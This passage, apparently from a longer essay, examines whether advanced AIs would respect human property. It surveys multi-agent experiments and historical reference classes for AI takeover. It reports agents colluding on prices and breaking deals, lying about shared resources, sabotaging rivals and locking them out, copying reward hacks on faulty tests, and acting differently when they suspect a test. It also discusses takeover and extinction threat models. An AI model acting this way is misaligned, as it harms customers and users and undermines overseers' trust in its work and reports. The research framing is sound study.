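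Some partnerships with wild animals support her. In parts of Africa, birds called honeyguides lead people to bees' nests in return for the wax, and both sides use calls the other recognises. Communication makes this exchange possible, but where people can easily buy sugar and no longer need the birds' help, many have stopped following them. Horses understood commands well enough to work for people for thousands of years, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from over 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, as tractors and cars replaced them.

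Among humans, too, the ability to communicate has not been enough to protect property. The Cherokee could negotiate as well as anyone and had signed treaties with the United States, but they still lost their homeland.

Grace accepts that humans will at some point be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us, but she argues that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. If we could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the kitchen, both sides would gain. People living on land that an AI wanted could make a similar deal. But the AI would have no selfish reason to pay them more than it would cost to remove them. If the land was worth 100 to the AI and removing them by force would cost 10, they could expect at most 10 for leaving.

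## How groups of AI agents behave today

Much of the argument so far depends on how AIs would treat others whose aims differ from theirs. Researchers can now study this in a limited way by putting several AI agents into the same market, game or project. These agents are language models that can send messages and use software tools. None of them is a superintelligence, and hardly any of the experiments involve human property, but the experiments do show whether patterns familiar from human history, such as cartels, broken treaties and greedy kings, appear in machines at all.

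### Cartels

In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight of the company's own Claude agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Fish and colleagues in which agents raised prices above the competitive level without communicating, although nobody had mentioned coordination to them. Innocuous changes to their instructions affected how much prices rose. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that agents avoid cutting prices partly because they expect retaliation, and that rivals respond to cuts with something like punishment.

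Patience also affects the prices agents set, as Thompson and Olson would expect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), patient agents running a recent commercial model priced 57 percent above the study's benchmark, while agents running the same model that considered only immediate profit priced 29 percent below it. Patient agents running DeepSeek-R1 priced 22 percent above the benchmark.

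The choice of model can change how buyers fare. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers running Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised with buyers more often than those running GPT-4.1. It also found that sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other.

These agents restrain themselves because of what others might do, which is roughly what Assadi expects of AIs with property. But a cartel protects its members at its customers' expense. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AIs would respect one another's property and ignore ours, and the agents' behavior fits that prediction at least as well as it fits Assadi's.

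### Broken promises

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year, during which they could email one another. According to Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, each bottle cost them $1.50, and Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

If every customer buys from the cheapest machine, a seller can earn more at first by breaking the deal. When all three charge $2.15 and share the customers equally, each earns about 22 cents per customer on the street. A seller who charges $2.14 gets all the customers and earns 64 cents on each. If the others then cut their prices to cost permanently, keeping the deal pays only if the seller values the next period's profit at least 66 percent as much as this period's.

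According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Claude Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, was more willing to enforce a cartel. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes its threat to start a price war unless a rival restored the agreed price.

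Agents also broke many promises in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate and then move at the same time. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games. On average, the share of promises broken ranged from 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51 percent for Kimi K2. The models broke 10 to 30 percent of their promises to stay neutral, but 66 to 76 percent of those to support another player's units.

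Duffy and colleagues, who studied models playing the board game Diplomacy, suggest that models make promises they can easily keep and break those that limit their freedom. Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes, because models often wrote support orders that the game rejected, and the study counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The game also rewards well-timed betrayal, so an honest person might break promises in it too.

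The wording of the instructions changed how aggressively the models played. With ordinary instructions, 59 percent of Mistral Small's orders kept units in place. When the instructions included warnings that holding still never wins, the figure fell to 24 percent.

### What a king leaves in the pool

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested whether agents would take more if they had more power. Four agents shared a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they left doubled after each round, up to $120, but the pool disappeared if they left less than $12. In one version, the agents were equals, and each could take up to $30 a round. In another, one agent, the king, chose last and could take everything that remained.

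Among equals, five of the six models that Borah reports in most detail kept the pool going for all twelve rounds in every run. With a king, four of the six lost it in every run. GPT-4o still kept it going in all five of its runs, and o3 did so in two.

The kings who emptied the pool also hurt themselves. An agent earned a third of a dollar for each dollar it took, plus a quarter of whatever everyone left. Suppose the three subjects take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who also takes $15 earns

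15/3 + 60/4 = $20

and the pool refills, so he earns $240 over twelve rounds. A king who takes all $75 earns $25 once and nothing afterwards. Olson's stationary bandit would not make this mistake. When Borah asked the models directly whether it paid more to grab everything or to preserve the pool, they answered correctly at least 92 percent of the time. They could work out the right policy but often did not follow it as king. This is better evidence of poor judgement than of greed, and a superintelligence would presumably do better.

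The more successful kings are a better guide to what a competent ruler might do. In the runs that Borah shows in detail, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the last round, then took a large share. Olson's theory predicts that a ruler will take more when he has no future income to protect.

Most of the models took more than people did in a 2011 experiment with the same payoffs, where 19 human kings took $18.16 on average. In the first round of Borah's game, GPT-4o took $17.40, GPT-5 took $25.80 and GPT-4o-mini took $72.60. The humans played only one round, so they had less reason to hold back.

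In another version, the king could announce the size of the pool before the others chose. The kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds.

### Feuds and truces

Anthropic also gave three copies of the same model conflicting orders to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. The test resembled something Anthropic had seen in real use, and Anthropic ran it 120 times for each model.

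The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and hid what they were doing. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or never reached a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. In many of these truces, the agents apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to decide. But the Mythos models were not simply gentler, since they often locked their rivals out before making peace.

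In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest and let the best-performing version win, much as Powell's rival claimants to a throne might draw lots. The losing agents accepted the result, even though the winner had looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language. By conceding, the losers also abandoned their users' instructions.

### Towns with constitutions

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The rules banned theft, violence and arson. Agents needed energy to stay alive. They could pass new rules or punish one another with 70 percent of the vote. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture.

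| Model | Alive after 15 days | Crime | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Rose quickly | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little | 0 |
| All four | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 15 |

The Claude town had no theft or violence, but it had more confirmed lies than any other town. In 18 cases, agents begged for credits by claiming they had none, although the town's accounts showed they had some.

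Agents also behaved differently depending on which other models they lived with. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions when they lived together, but in only 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no crimes when they lived together, but three in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues report one run per town and used cheaper models, though they say that repeated runs ended in much the same way. The study shows that how a town turns out can depend heavily on its agents' model, but it is not a reliable ranking of the models.

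Self-government seems to help most when there is enough for everyone. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and voted on binding laws. Self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when the fishery could not support all five agents. The agents drafted laws to remove members but almost never passed them.

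### How cheating spreads

Filan worried that once one AI robbed humans, others would have less reason to hold back. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a much milder form of this problem in 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to satisfy the test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it.

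Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when it showed only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' code, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

Vaid compares this to people's readiness to break a rule after seeing others get away with it. But a teammate's cheat also showed agents how to pass an otherwise impossible test. To separate the effect of permission from the effect of learning the technique, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed the information about it in the record. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. So permission mattered, but many agents copied a working method even after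 its acceptance had been reversed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 34 percent of the agents who saw one cheated.

A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating much more if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82 percent when the record marked it as accepted. If robbery spread among AIs in a similar way, the response to the first robbery would matter a great deal, but cheating on a faulty test is very different from taking someone's property.

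The results depended on both the wording and the model. Adding one sentence, which explained that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests, raised the number of agents that cheated before seeing another agent do so from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted.

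### Imitation or circumstance

These agents may resemble people only because they imitate the cartels, feuds and bad rulers in the human writing they were trained on. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) asked agents to write a constitution for AI agents and found that their creativity was limited, which fits earlier research showing that models mostly recombine their training data.

Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names to test whether two models were just acting out stock characters. Both behaved almost exactly as before, so they were not. They might still have recognised the game, since textbooks often discuss shared resources that people overuse.

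Price-fixing is better evidence that some of these patterns do not depend on human writing. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* notes that older pricing programs, which learned by trial and error, also kept prices high and punished rivals who cut them. These programs had not learned from any text, so their behaviour came from the situation, much as respect for owners does in the hawk-dove-bourgeois game. Price-fixing would therefore probably survive a change in how developers train AI. We have no similar reason to expect that an agent's apologies, or its reluctance to expel a neighbour, would survive one.

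Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results. Human habits that don't help the model get results could fade. Andon Labs, quoted by Claude World, links misconduct in the vending tests to this shift from training helpful assistants to training models to achieve goals. Research cited by Borah found that models trained to reason at length contributed less to a common fund and were less willing to pay to punish those who gave nothing. If that continued, it would weaken Assadi's suggestion that AIs might police one another.

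But reinforcement learning could also teach agents to punish cheaters if doing so were rewarded, and Mythos 5's truces suggest that newer models are not always less cooperative. Anthropic concludes that language models have learned the content of human history but have not necessarily acquired the dispositions it produced in people.

### When the model suspects a test

Claude Opus 4.8 was often aware that its vending business was a simulation. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* points out that a model can excuse price-fixing if it thinks no real person will suffer, much as someone might bluff at poker but not in a business deal. A model might also behave better than usual because it suspects that its developers are watching. Because suspicion could make behavior either worse or better, researchers cannot simply adjust their results to account for it. They also cannot rely on the model's explanations,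 because its written reasoning may leave out the real causes of its behavior.

Suspicion is less of a problem for comparisons within an experiment. Vaid's agents had much the same reasons to be suspicious whether the record accepted a cheat or rejected it, so suspicion alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two conditions. It could still make the overall rate of cheating a poor guide to how often agents would cheat in real work.

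### From these agents to superintelligence

Experiments can show what a particular model does under particular instructions, and they can refute general claims, such as that AIs always keep their bargains or can never make peace. But they give little basis for predicting what a far more capable model would do, because behaviour can change so much from one model to the next. Earlier Claude models negotiated deceptively and Opus 4.8 largely did not, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the deception returned in Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

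The experiments also leave out the most important situation, in which an AI could actually take over. The king in Borah's experiment had power only because the rules gave it to him. He could not replace his subjects with machines or find another use for their land, as a superintelligence might. Researchers cannot safely create that situation, and a very capable AI might recognise a staged version.

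Anthropic found that agents running on the same model often make the same choice, which does affect the earlier arguments about many AIs. When 30 of them started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In Filan's example, each of a hundred AIs has a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humans. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one does so is 39 percent. If they always make the same choice, the chance is 0.5 percent, but all hundred would expropriate humans together, leaving none to stop the others. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to differ more than its own did, because they will have different histories and makers.

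## How cases are chosen and combined

Vaid could put thousands of AI agents in the same situation and count how many cheated. Nobody can do that with conquests or revolutions, so someone who argues from history has to choose among events that happened once. Both sides of the dispute over AI can find many that support their view.

### Two lists from the same past

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay from January 2026, lists similar past events for thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong. Its examples of takeover include Cortés, Pizarro, the Norman conquest of England, rabbits in Australia and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him. Examples later in the essay include cancer, Soviet biology and Harvard's drift away from training Puritan ministers. The author wrote it with extensive help from AI models, so a long list of precedents is now easy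 to produce.

The list shows that these patterns have caused serious harm before, but not how often they do, because it mostly leaves out the cases that ended well. Suppose rulers hired mercenaries 1,000 times and the mercenaries turned on them 50 times. In all 50 cases the ruler depended on an armed force he could not control, but the same was true in the other 950. The risk was 5 percent, but someone who read only about the 50 cases could not calculate it.

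One reader objected that life flourishes despite cancer and parasites, most companies serve their shareholders fairly well, and few governments have fallen under the control of their own guards. The reader thought a list of failures needed an argument that the defences in these cases would not work against a superintelligence. The author agreed that the essay should have included successful defences. There may be a good argument that they would not work against a superintelligence, since immune systems had hundreds of millions of years to adapt to cancer and nobody has practised containing a superintelligence.

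Another reader pointed out that the famous story of a Soviet factory making huge, useless nails to meet its production target apparently began as a 1954 cartoon in a satirical magazine. A real case from 1959 makes much the same point, when officials in the Ryazan region slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock to keep a promise of more meat. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the nail story, but people who collect examples have little reason to check the ones that fit.

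Another writer, asking what a misaligned AI would do with power, compiled the opposite kind of list. It sorts relations between parties with different goals into mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference. People protect bees because they need pollinators, swim away from jellyfish instead of exterminating them, and ignore plankton. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, possibly because the wolves keep other predators away. Such relations far outnumber exterminations, so the writer concludes that a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us.

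Most of that total comes from species that live where people do not and have nothing people want. If we counted only large animals on land that people wanted to farm, steep declines would be much more common. The writer concedes that human indifference has been bad for rainforest animals. The list also includes domestication as a good outcome, because pet cats no longer have to hunt. Anyone who thinks it would be catastrophic for AIs to keep humans as pets would count those cases differently.

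The same writer argues that greater ability would not make catastrophe more likely, because an AI would need fewer resources to avoid humans as well as to destroy them. That holds only if the two amounts fall at about the same rate. If an AI needs 60 units of resources to avoid humans and 100 to destroy them, it avoids them. If greater ability cuts the first amount by 80 percent and the second by 90 percent, they become 12 and 10, and the AI destroys them. We do not know which would fall faster.

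### What counts as one case

The choice of reference class can settle the answer before anyone looks at a particular event.

| Reference class | What usually happened to the weaker side | What tilts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests | It lost its independence and often much of its land | A meeting counts only if the stronger side attacked and won |
| All contacts between peoples | Trade, tribute and occasional war | Many of the peoples were about equally strong |
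| Changes of elite | The old elite often kept some wealth | Old and new elites belonged to the same society |
| Relations between species | Usually very little, but many large animals died out | Animals cannot bargain, and most species have nothing people want |

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) shows how an estimate can depend on which cases are counted. About half of all species of very large animals died out between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, as people spread across the world. If humans are the only past example of a newly arrived, far more intelligent species, the average share of these species lost after such an arrival is 50 percent. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and the other seven have caused no known extinctions. If all eight count as intelligent newcomers, the average is 6.25 percent. It falls further if all primates count,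 and it changes again if we count genera, which are groups of related species.

| Who counts as an intelligent newcomer | Average share of large-animal species lost | Average share of large-animal genera lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% | 67% |
| Great apes | 6.25% | 17% |
| All primates | 0.11% | 0.93% |

All six figures come from the same extinctions. To choose between the rows, we need a theory of what made humans so destructive. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. This suggests that intelligence gives a species that kind of power over others only above some threshold, or when combined with something like the shared learning that Henrich describes. If so, the top row is the relevant one for superintelligence, but it describes the effects of only one species.

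Counting is also difficult when the event has never happened. Freitas-Groff estimates the chance that a threatening invention will cause human extinction, given that none has so far. The method starts from a standard assumption about unknown frequencies, under which the estimate after *n* inventions without an extinction is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Seven broad types of invention would give about 6.3 percent and 80 separate inventions about 0.6 percent, which matches the range of Freitas-Groff's own estimates under different groupings. The lack of an extinction so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to study a record that included one.

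Survivorship bias distorts the historical record in both directions. Peoples destroyed long ago may have left no account of it, so we probably undercount the worst outcomes. But a caravan that traded peacefully gave chroniclers little to write about, and the failed expeditions to Florida are much less famous than Cortés's conquest of Mexico. It is hard to say which error is larger.

The result also depends on whether we count meetings or people. Suppose a strong society trades peacefully with nine groups of 1,000 people each and conquers a tenth group of one million. It conquered 10 percent of the groups it met, but 99 percent of the people. Someone asking what AIs would do to humanity as a whole might reasonably prefer either figure.

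### Averaging the answers

Freitas-Groff also compared AI with other threats to human survival, earlier technologies, defective products, and governments and companies. Estimates based on these classes of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03 to 4 percent.

Those two averages differ because they are calculated differently. Suppose one class implies a risk of 50 percent and another 0.1 percent. The ordinary mean is 25 percent. The geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters prefer, is about 3 percent. It is lower because a class with a very low risk pulls it down sharply, whereas the ordinary mean depends mostly on the class with the high risk. In Freitas-Groff's data, the choice of mean changes the result more than a hundredfold.

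The same exercise suggests that AI would control between 5 and 60 percent of the resources now available to humans, with averages of roughly 16 to 26 percent. These estimates may matter more than the extinction figures to someone worried about property. But they combine very different measures, such as the share of land humans use and the share of the economy governments spend, and none of these measures shows whether the previous holders agreed to the change.

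Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep proposing a different reference class. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which beliefs lead to a high or low estimate. A high estimate of extinction risk, for example, depends largely on using humans' treatment of other animals as a comparison. Knowing this is useful, though it may not bring people closer to agreement.

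The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a 2023 experiment in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discussed the subject for eight weeks. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct.

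At the start, the typical worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.1 percent. At the end, the figures were 20 and 0.12 percent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Several of those who became less worried credited growing public attention to AI risk rather than the sceptics' arguments.

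The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, to a broader set of very bad outcomes, including large falls in population or well-being. They disagreed mostly about when AI would become the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the worried group. So "the world changes slowly" seems to have been mainly a claim about speed, and less about what AIs would do with power once they had it.

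### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Barnett argued in 2024 that people often mistake analogies about AI for arguments. One of his examples compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may seem charming until it grows up and tears someone's face off. He asks why the comparison uses a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a well-raised creature could turn out to be dangerous, but someone who claims that AIs are likely to be dangerous needs some reason to think they resemble chimpanzees more than dogs.

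He distinguishes three uses of analogy: explaining an idea, giving someone a picture, and supplying a case from a reference class. He thinks only the last can support a prediction, and only if the speaker has looked for all the relevant cases, not just those that suit the conclusion. By that standard, his own comparison of humanity with the British aristocracy should also consider the Irish and German landowners.

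One reply is that an analogy can make a single point without implying that two things are alike in general. A physics textbook can compare an electromagnetic field to a shaking string without suggesting that the field is made of fibre. On this view, critics should ask whether the particular point is right. This defends Kokotajlo's use of the conquistadors as a counterexample, but not using the story of Cortés to conclude that humanity's prospects are poor.

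Another suggestion is to offer analogies in pairs. A writer who compares AIs to conquerors would also describe the most plausible alternative analogy, perhaps immigrants or companies, and explain why AIs are closer to one than the other. This takes more work, but it forces the writer to name the features that matter. With conquerors and immigrants, for example, the writer would have to say whether AIs would arrive as an organised force or take jobs and acquire property individually.

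Critics also doubt that Barnett can do without analogies. He expects AIs to enter society gradually, in roles that people have shaped for them, and calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One critic replied that this is still reasoning by analogy, because it assumes without saying so that later systems will resemble today's. Barnett can answer that today's AIs already exist and, unlike chimpanzees, are the ancestors of later ones. That is a good reason to give current AIs some weight, though their behaviour has already changed a good deal from one model to the next.

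### Comparisons that end up in law

A badly chosen comparison can do harm even if it never changes a forecast. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas lists 55 comparisons for AI, among them a brain, an alien, a slave, a weapon, a pollutant and "autocomplete on steroids". Each draws attention to different policies. People who see AI as a product will think of safety standards and recalls, while those who see it as a weapon will worry about its spread to other countries.

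Maas gives examples from earlier technology. The US military treated computer networks as "cyberspace", another domain of war like land or sea. This expanded its role in network security and helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command. In lawsuits over image generators, artists have called the programs collage tools that store copies of their work. Defenders of the programs compare them to an inspector who measures every picture and keeps only the measurements. A court's choice between these descriptions could determine whether it finds that the companies broke copyright law.

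A metaphor's effect has limits. In a 2011 study, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured more policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more support to measures like those used in public health. But most people in the virus group still chose law and order.

The same historical comparison can also support opposite laws. In Maas's list, comparing AIs to slaves suggests that people should own and direct them completely and give them no legal standing. Salib and Goldstein also picture AIs as owned, with nothing to lose, but conclude that the law should give them rights. The choice of law could also affect whether a prediction comes true. For example, if legislators see AIs as invaders and refuse to let them own anything, they remove the shared property system that Assadi expects to restrain them.

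### What economists assume

Kulveit argues in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that economic models also depend on human history, though less obviously than a list of precedents does. An economist reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. Kulveit thinks the mathematics is usually right, but economists choose what to leave out by looking at human economies. Advanced AI could make what they left out important.

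Property is the clearest example. Most models, like Trammell and Patel's, assume that somebody enforces property rights, so they are not evidence that those rights would survive.

Most models also assume that we can count the parties. A program can copy itself, split or merge with another, so it may be unclear whether a thousand copies are a thousand traders or one. This is a problem for Assadi's argument, which depends on AIs fearing one another, because copies that regard themselves as one agent might have no reason to fear each other.

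AI may also erase the distinction between capital and labour. A tractor makes a farmer more productive, but it cannot learn a new job, and nobody can manufacture another farmer. An AI could be bought and copied like a tractor and could learn like a farmer. Kulveit notes that economists face a similar puzzle with slave economies, where the same people were both workers and assets.

He also doubts that comparative advantage, which Thompson relies on, will keep people employed. If an AI's owner can start another copy, the owner pays only the running cost to use it for simple work. If a copy could do a day's human work for one cent, people could still find work, as the theory predicts, but nobody would pay them more than a cent a day.

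A critic in the comments asks which published conclusions fail. Models that predict very fast growth, or a falling share of income for workers, do not seem to depend on stable human preferences or a world without AI consumers. Kulveit replies that the central assumptions have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding for a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu and about a 1 in 100 chance for Trammell and Patel's essay. He names Anton Korinek as an economist who avoids the mistake.

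The critic seems right about workers' share of income, since machines could drive wages down whoever owned them. But whether today's owners and their heirs would receive the rest depends entirely on property, so Kulveit is right on that point. An economist who agrees with him adds that journal reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions, so small changes to established models are much easier to publish. If so, the published models are also a biased sample.

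### Ten assumptions at 60 percent

Kulveit puts the chance that ten assumptions are all correct at 0.6 percent if each is 60 percent likely to be. That figure is right only if the assumptions are independent, and they probably are not.

Suppose there is an even chance that the world after human-level AI will be fairly familiar. In a familiar world each assumption has a 95 percent chance of being right, and in a strange one it has a 25 percent chance. Each is still 60 percent likely overall. But the chance that all ten hold is now

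0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 30 percent,

which is fifty times higher. If the ten always stood or fell together, it would be 60 percent. The connection can also work the other way. Kulveit points out that some economists assume both that comparative advantage will protect human workers and that anyone can buy and copy AIs. The more easily people can copy AIs, the less the first assumption helps, so the two are less likely to hold together than their separate probabilities suggest.

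An analysis can also reach a true conclusion from false assumptions. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and each wrong assumption reverses it, two errors cancel out. With ten independent assumptions, each 40 percent likely to be wrong, the answer is right almost exactly half the time, because that is how often the number of errors is even. The calculation therefore gives no reason to believe the opposite of what the economist concluded. It supports Kulveit's milder advice to admit that one does not know.

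People have also used this kind of multiplication to predict that advanced AI will arrive late. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the probability of each step they considered necessary, assuming the earlier steps had happened. They multiplied these to get a 0.4 percent chance that AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. That figure looks very low next to Legg's even odds on roughly human-level AI by 2028, although Legg is predicting something less demanding.

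Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not assume independence, but long chains can still produce estimates that are too low, because forecasters rarely feel comfortable giving any step a probability of 99 percent. If they give ten steps 80 percent each, the result is 11 percent, whatever the subject. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He adds that people fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the early steps had happened, and treat some steps as necessary when there are ways around them.

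Predictions of catastrophe can also depend on several premises all being true. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises and got about 5 percent, which he later raised to more than 10 percent. To be 95 percent sure of catastrophe on that argument, someone would need to be about 99 percent sure of each premise. Assadi's hopes also depend on several conditions. If he needs many AIs, shared institutions, imperfect coordination and no AI able to win alone, and each is 80 percent likely given the others, the chance that all four hold is only 41 percent.

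Some pessimists reply that any one of many causes could produce a catastrophe. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how this argument can go wrong when someone slightly overestimates the probability of each cause and adds up the estimates. If each of the thirteen risks in *Precedents for the Unprecedented* were 10 percent likely, adding them would give 130 percent, which is impossible. The chance of at least one would be 75 percent if the risks were independent, but 10 percent if all thirteen happened together whenever alignment failed and never otherwise.

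Precedents add less evidence when they share a cause. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AIs would seize human property, and that each relevant conquest doubles the odds. Five independent conquests would raise the chance to 89 percent. But if all five happened for the same reason, such as a sudden lead in ships and weapons, they might together count as little more than one, and the chance would rise only to about 33 percent. The victories of Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque may be closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

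### Where theories of AI come from

The problems with selection and counting are hard to avoid by reasoning about AI directly, because people have drawn their theories of AI behaviour from human and animal cases as well. Fearon developed his account of bargaining to explain wars between states, and Olson's theory of restraint began with a Chinese warlord. Someone who applies either theory to AI is using history, even if the final argument mentions only payoffs and discount factors.

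Freitas-Groff argues that most arguments for instrumental convergence concern intelligence or goals in general, so they should also apply to intelligent animals. If almost any capable agent seeks resources and power, we should see some sign of this in apes and people. The seven other great ape species never took over anything, which counts slightly against a simple version of the thesis. A supporter can answer that those apes are not capable enough, but then humans are the only past species that supports the thesis, and the supporter has to explain what humans had that the other apes lacked.

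Formal results also depend on judgment. Turner's theorems about power don't rely on evidence from animals or human history, but applying them to an AI requires someone to judge whether its goals would resemble a random draw from possible goals.

Engelsberg Ideas' *Making sense of the AI revolution* recommends combining history with research on animal minds, since each is an imperfect guide alone. This makes sense here because they have different weaknesses. Human history contains contracts, courts and treaties, but the people on both sides were about equally intelligent. Humans are far more intelligent than other animals, but the animals could not make an offer or understand a threat. Humans dealing with a superintelligence would face a similar gap in intelligence but could still negotiate. Even Yudkowsky and Soares rely on hens, mice and the dodo for much of their case.
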